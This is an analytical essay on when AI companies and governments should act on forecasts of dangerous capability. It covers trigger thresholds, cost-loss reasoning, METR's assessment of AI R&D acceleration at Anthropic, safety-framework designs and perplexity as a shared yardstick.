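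### How far below the threshold to act

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of software tasks AI models succeed at 50% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work, doubles about every 3.6 months.

Suppose that models become dangerous at some task length and that a protective response takes six months. The length grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, during the response. The trigger therefore has to sit at 31% of the dangerous length or lower. In general,

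trigger = threshold × 2^(−response time / doubling time)

The table gives the highest safe trigger as a share of the threshold.

| Doubling time | 3-month response | 6-month response | 12-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 months | 75% | 56% | 31% |
| 3.6 months | 56% | 31% | 10% |
| 1.8 months | 31% | 10% | 1% |

The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If the danger began at 160 hours, about a month of work, the trigger would be about 50 hours. Models would reach the trigger in about three months and the threshold in about nine. But nobody knows the task length at which the danger begins. If it could be as low as 80 hours, the trigger would have to be 25 hours to be safe in every case, and models have already passed that.

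The response time has to include the time needed to measure and decide. An eleven-week assessment followed by a six-month response would lower the trigger to about 19% of the threshold.

A faster response has the opposite effect. A company that can stop in three months instead of six can wait until 56% of the threshold, and will probably have fewer false alarms. Preparing to stop is therefore useful even to people who distrust forecasts. Jack Clark of Anthropic has reproduced a statement, backed by the company's CEO and others, that society may need "the option to buy time".

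### When acting is worth its cost

If acting costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise happen with probability p, the average loss from waiting is pL, so acting is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L. Weather forecasters use the same rule for decisions such as whether to salt roads before a possible frost.

A pause that costs $20 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion loss is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 2%. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, someone who acts at exactly 2% will have acted unnecessarily 49 times out of 50. A false alarm therefore doesn't show, by itself, that the trigger was too low.

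Different actions need different probabilities. The costs and losses here are invented:

| Action | Cost | Loss avoided | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Three-month pause | 50 | 500 | 10% |
| One-year halt | 300 | 800 | 37.5% |

The last column compares each action with doing nothing. The halt beats the pause only when the probability is above 83%, because it costs 250 more and avoids 300 more in losses.

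This rule treats the choice as now or never. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that treating a choice this way undervalues waiting when only one of the options is irreversible. In their example, the owner of a natural area can preserve it now and still develop it after learning more about its value, but can't restore it once it has been developed.

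The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose publication brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. In the second year, it has a 90% chance of bringing another 10 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 150.

| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 4 |
| Never publish | 0 |
| Wait a year, then publish if harmless | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

Publishing now is better than never publishing. Waiting has a higher expected value than publishing now, unless the developer has less than a 44% chance of learning the answer within the year.

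Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever choice people can undo, and that isn't always the cautious one. A company that pauses alone might permanently lose its lead to a less careful rival.

### AI research that speeds itself up

A company has already used a forecast this way for AI research, where better AI systems help to build the next ones. The usual condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that each doubling of research effort more than doubles software performance, meaning the capability a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power.

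Let r be the number of software doublings that each doubling of cumulative research effort brings. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits progress, each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months |
| 1 | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months |
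| 3.6 | under 4 weeks |

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 analysis for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r. That range allows for both a rapid acceleration and research that almost stops.

Part of the dispute concerns experiments, which need computing power as well as researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which computing power and labour matter equally. In this model, doubling the AI labour raises research effort by only 41%, and without more chips, r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues, using a different model, put the feedback at about 60% of the strength needed, but they relied on engineers' reports of their own productivity.

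### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and held about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

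Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, give the figures behind this:

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Same index, other statistical assumptions | 1.1–2.9 |
| Same index, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
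| Staff's view of their own work, informal polls | about 12 |

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the present acceleration in AI progress. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It found no bottleneck holding progress back, but cautioned that the speed-up may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade.

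Cotra tries to connect the polls and the benchmarks, which measure different things. If software and computing power each contributed half of earlier progress, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve three times as fast while computing power contributes the same as before. If researchers and experiments matter equally, this takes nine times as much research labour. Cotra's range is four to nine, rising to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find. Ten is close to the staff's 12, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If the all-developer figure of 1.4 replaces the doubling, the same arithmetic gives only about three times as much labour.

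Kwa (2026), also at METR, had used a different method in July. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and from this Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

Doubling the pace doesn't show that r is above the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. A company might double its pace once, by giving every researcher a capable assistant, and then stay there. Only further increases, without faster growth in chips or staff, would show that the acceleration was self-sustaining. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on the pace continuing to compound in this way.

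Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. His concern is reasonable, since publishing evidence of an acceleration could add to the acceleration. But the redactions also leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

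### The August risk report

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of just under two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version.

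METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "about two" would have been much more informative than "less than two".

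In an earlier review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do it by itself. Its November assessment described such an acceleration.

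### Anthropic's declaration

Anthropic's safety policy counts its threshold as met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said it had relied on the models it expected to build and its general rate of progress, not on measurements of existing models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

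Anthropic was right not to wait for clearer measurements. If the uncertainty in METR's main benchmark estimate is roughly lognormal, there was about a 40% chance that the true speed-up was already above two. The estimate would not have met a rule that required its whole 95% interval to be above two, but the cost rule would have justified any precaution worth taking at that probability.

A forecast can justify acting before a system crosses a threshold, but the system still hasn't crossed it. Anthropic's policy uses "met" for both a crossed threshold and a forecast one, which makes the forecast hard to check. If progress slows in 2027, outsiders won't know how large an acceleration Anthropic expected or when it was expected to happen. It would be better to publish the measured speed-up, the estimated probability that it will exceed a factor of two, and the expected date separately.

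Little changed in public after the declaration. Anthropic announced no pause, and the 8 July version of its policy was still in force when it updated its policy page on 2 December. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had proposed principles for legislation in November and listed voluntary steps towards them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) had already interpreted the original prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only with the rest of the industry and expected to lose to rivals if it did not automate its research.

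Since no protective action visibly had to begin on 10 November, Anthropic's threshold served as a public warning and not as a trigger.

### Three ways to set a trigger

Most company policies use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds of three companies. OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on a model's abilities, while Google DeepMind's depends on the extra harm the model is likely to cause, so a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, two months before it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

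These policies also leave companies a lot of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of the policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so crossing a threshold doesn't oblige the company to take them.

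Anterola and colleagues propose expected-harm thresholds for misuse. They multiply the number of attacks per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then adjust for how the developer releases the model. Suppose there are 10,000 attacks a year, each success costs $10 million, and a model available to the public over the internet raises the success rate from 1% to 1.5%. The extra harm is $500 million a year. If publishing the weights tripled exposure, the extra harm would be $1.5 billion a year. Under a limit of $1 billion a year, the developer could sell access to the model but not publish the weights.

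This puts different releases on one scale and makes the assumptions visible, but nobody could confirm the result by watching total losses. Anterola and colleagues start from cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so an extra $1 billion is 0.2% of the central estimate. They describe their inputs as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a limit for biological weapons.

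For automated AI research, they propose a trend-break test instead. Testers choose a measure of progress, fit a baseline trend, and check whether new models break it. The test requires no estimate of harm, but the result depends on the baseline. Epoch AI found that progress on its capability index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A further doubling would make progress nearly four times as fast as it was before that date. Epoch AI's data include a model from November 2025, so it identified the break at least 19 months after it happened.

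Combining companies' figures can also create a break in the trend that no single company experienced. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic had come to account for more of the total.

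Trend breaks take time to confirm. If a test needs six months of data and the response takes another six, a company working at double speed will by then have made progress that would have taken two years at its old pace. A trend-break test is therefore better for confirming an earlier forecast than for triggering the first response.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that come next, and its perplexity is e^loss. At a perplexity of 8, the model is as uncertain as if eight tokens were equally likely.

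Kaplan (2026) explains the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. Population pacing would similarly limit the number of agents. One advantage of using loss is that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks.

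Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that using it as a measure would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's figures support the first objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training. A limit just beyond GPT-4's level could have caught GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model, and missed the more capable GPT-5.2.

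Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 2 and 2.5, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but companies would still have to test on the same text, and it would have to be text that none of their models had seen in training.

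Even if scores were perfectly comparable, forecasters would need to know how they relate to danger. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. AI developers have no equivalent of the debris modellers' formula for collisions.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three other quantities: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee their actions, and how companies divide their computing power. The first and third are closer than perplexity to the causes of self-accelerating research. Perplexity is still worth publishing as an early reading of one stage of training. Pachocki proposed roughly this use, alongside other measurements.

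### The case against acting on forecasts

Forecasters have a poor record, including on tipping points, as the scattered dates for an Atlantic collapse showed. They also underestimated how much AI research would accelerate in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. One episode can't show that forecasts usually err in this direction, but it does show that forecasting errors can also make people act too late, so a poor record isn't automatically a reason to wait.

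The cost rule doesn't require an exact probability either. If a precaution is worthwhile when the probability is above 2%, forecasters who say 10% and 50% should both support it. If it is worthwhile only above 30%, only the forecaster who says 50% should support it, and it may be worth waiting for better evidence.

Lost benefits are a more serious objection. Delaying a model also delays whatever medical research or software repairs it would have produced, and those losses belong in C. Leaving them out would make C look small for almost any pause. Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore the next warning. Both problems are reasons to start with short actions that have a low C.

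Companies can also influence the measures. A developer that doesn't want to stop can choose a favourable baseline or report 1.97 as less than two, and a developer that wants to impress investors might exaggerate its expected progress. Outside evaluators help, but METR controlled only its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic decided what evidence the public could see. Companies can manipulate observed measurements in the same way, so this risk is a reason for independent access to the data whether or not the trigger rests on a forecast.

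Acting on a forecast can also prevent people from testing it. If a company pauses and nothing bad happens, the pause may have worked or may have been unnecessary. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers do. Forecasters should therefore predict what will happen if nobody acts, and include some predictions about earlier events that people can check before the pause begins.

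The *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts wrote for a large group of governments, described this problem in January 2025 as the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, and governments that wait may leave society unprotected. The report described two approaches that may ease the dilemma. Some frameworks trigger specific measures when new evidence of risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release.

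The first approach works only if the evidence arrives early enough. At Anthropic, progress sped up from about October 2025, but METR's assessment didn't become public until November 2026. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, task lengths grow about tenfold in a year. Adaptation buffers have the same weakness, since defenders can't use time that passes before they learn of a capability.

If developers must show evidence of safety before a release, uncertainty delays the release rather than the protection. This rule suits irreversible decisions, such as publishing weights, if developers know what evidence would be enough. It is harder to apply to research inside a company, where there may be no release to delay and staff can use each new model to work on the next as soon as they have access to it.

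For internal research, a forecast alone could justify a short pause that ends automatically unless new measurements support extending it. In the earlier example, a short pause would limit the loss from a false alarm to 50, compared with 300 for a year-long halt. The company would need to choose those measurements before the pause started and give an outside evaluator access to them. Otherwise, it could extend or end the pause for reasons nobody else could check.
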